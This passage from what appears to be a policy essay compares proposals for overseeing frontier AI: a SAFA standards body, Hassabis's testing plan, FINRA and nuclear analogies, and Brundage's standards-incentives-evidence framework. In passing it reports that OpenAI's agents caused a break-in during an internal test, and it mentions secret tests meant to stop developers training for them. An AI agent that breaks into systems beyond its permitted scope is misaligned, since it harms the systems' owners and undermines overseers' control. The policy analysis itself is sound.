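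Companies would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling in the United States. The tests might change every quarter, and the body would eventually keep some secret so that developers couldn't train for them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

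Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. But the government's plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

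The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, by early 2027. This removes one of the main things that made nuclear peer inspection effective:

| What helped nuclear peer inspection | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as planned in September |
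|---|---|---|
| A regulator could shut a plant | Federal oversight, and later perhaps a ban on selling untested models | No government oversight |
| Every operator belonged | Any frontier model, open or closed, from any country | Meta and many open-model developers outside at first |
| Operators rarely competed | Direct competitors | Direct competitors |
| Leaving could cost a utility its insurance | Voluntary at first | Membership rules undecided |
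| Inspectors watched daily operations | Tests shortly before release | Undecided whether it will do its own tests |

Competition between AI companies limits who can inspect them. Utilities lend each other experienced staff, but OpenAI is unlikely to let a Google engineer read its training records. A standards body would therefore need its own inspectors, who might know less about the work than people who do it every day.

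Testing a model 30 days before release would also come too late to prevent an accident like July's break-in, which OpenAI's agents caused during an internal test. A slowdown coordinated by SAFA would carry antitrust risks. American courts have often protected financial self-regulators from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them closely, but SAFA would have no such supervisor.

FINRA has a mixed record even with a supervisor. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than spend what it takes to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes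 from finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise plan for making it compulsory. This is the most useful criticism of Hassabis's proposal, which would make the system compulsory "once the tests work" but sets no date and lets the companies help decide whether the tests work. Congress could set the date in advance.

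### Standards, incentives and evidence

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI requires a detailed agreement on what counts as safe enough, a reason for developers to comply, and proof that they are complying. Checking such plans against these three requirements is a simple way to find what they lack.

| | Standards | Incentives | Evidence |
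|---|---|---|---|
| **European code and AI Act** | Broad principles | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Official requests, and evaluators the developer appoints |
| **California's SB 53** | Each developer writes its own | Fines of up to $1 million | Published reports and whistleblowers |
| **White House Accord** | Minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 | None in law | An outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
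| **SAFA** | Its main purpose | None announced | Approved auditors |
| **Amodei's June plan** | Tests for four risks | The government can block a release | Compulsory outside tests |

The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the December meeting that the accord's deadlines come from. These deadlines make the accord more concrete than it was in September.

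American arrangements are weakest on incentives. Brundage would prefer federal fines, supported by pressure from insurers, investors and large customers. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes one attempt, a small exchange's proposal to require yearly independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards. Companies could presumably avoid the requirement by listing elsewhere. Government purchasing is more powerful, but it can weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" did.

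*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, focuses mainly on evidence. It summarises its approach as "trust but verify" and supports it with historical examples. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. In both cases, the public could have learned the truth earlier through independent checks.

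Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean that AI companies have the same motives. Still, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated its acceleration, which is the kind of gap independent checks are supposed to reveal. The tobacco case is also relevant to the fight over state AI laws, because a weak federal rule overrode states' attempts at a stronger response.

The report's examples of successful regulation are pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Seat belts save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. But these examples leave out military competition, one of the strongest pressures on frontier AI, because no government feared that requiring seat belts would put it at a military disadvantage. One of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The National. His move shows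 how easily experts go between advising governments and working for developers, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

### Does AI change too fast for these comparisons?

Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars in 1968. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues admit that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. They also point out that software, unlike pesticides and buildings, doesn't stay within a country's borders. People can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

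The usual reply to the worry that AI is moving too fast to control is that earlier technologies seemed that way too. Physicists went from discovering fission to exploding a bomb in less than seven years. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Biologists learned to move genes between species in 1973, and the American government had rules for it three years later.

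These examples are a good reason not to give up early, but they don't show that AI will turn out the same way. Encryption also looked impossible to contain, and nobody managed to contain it. Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology while a developer is training a model, since training needs rare equipment in very large buildings, but it resembles encryption software once the weights are public or stolen. Controls that apply before release, such as strong security and early testing, therefore have a much better chance of working than controls on people who already have a copy.

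To help oversight keep up with AI development, Hassabis would revise his tests every quarter, and an aviation-style regulator could approve a developer's procedures instead of reviewing every version from scratch. Neither plan would cover every model, though. Kahn points out that a country could build a dangerous model purely for its own military, and a rule about selling models in the United States would not apply to that model.
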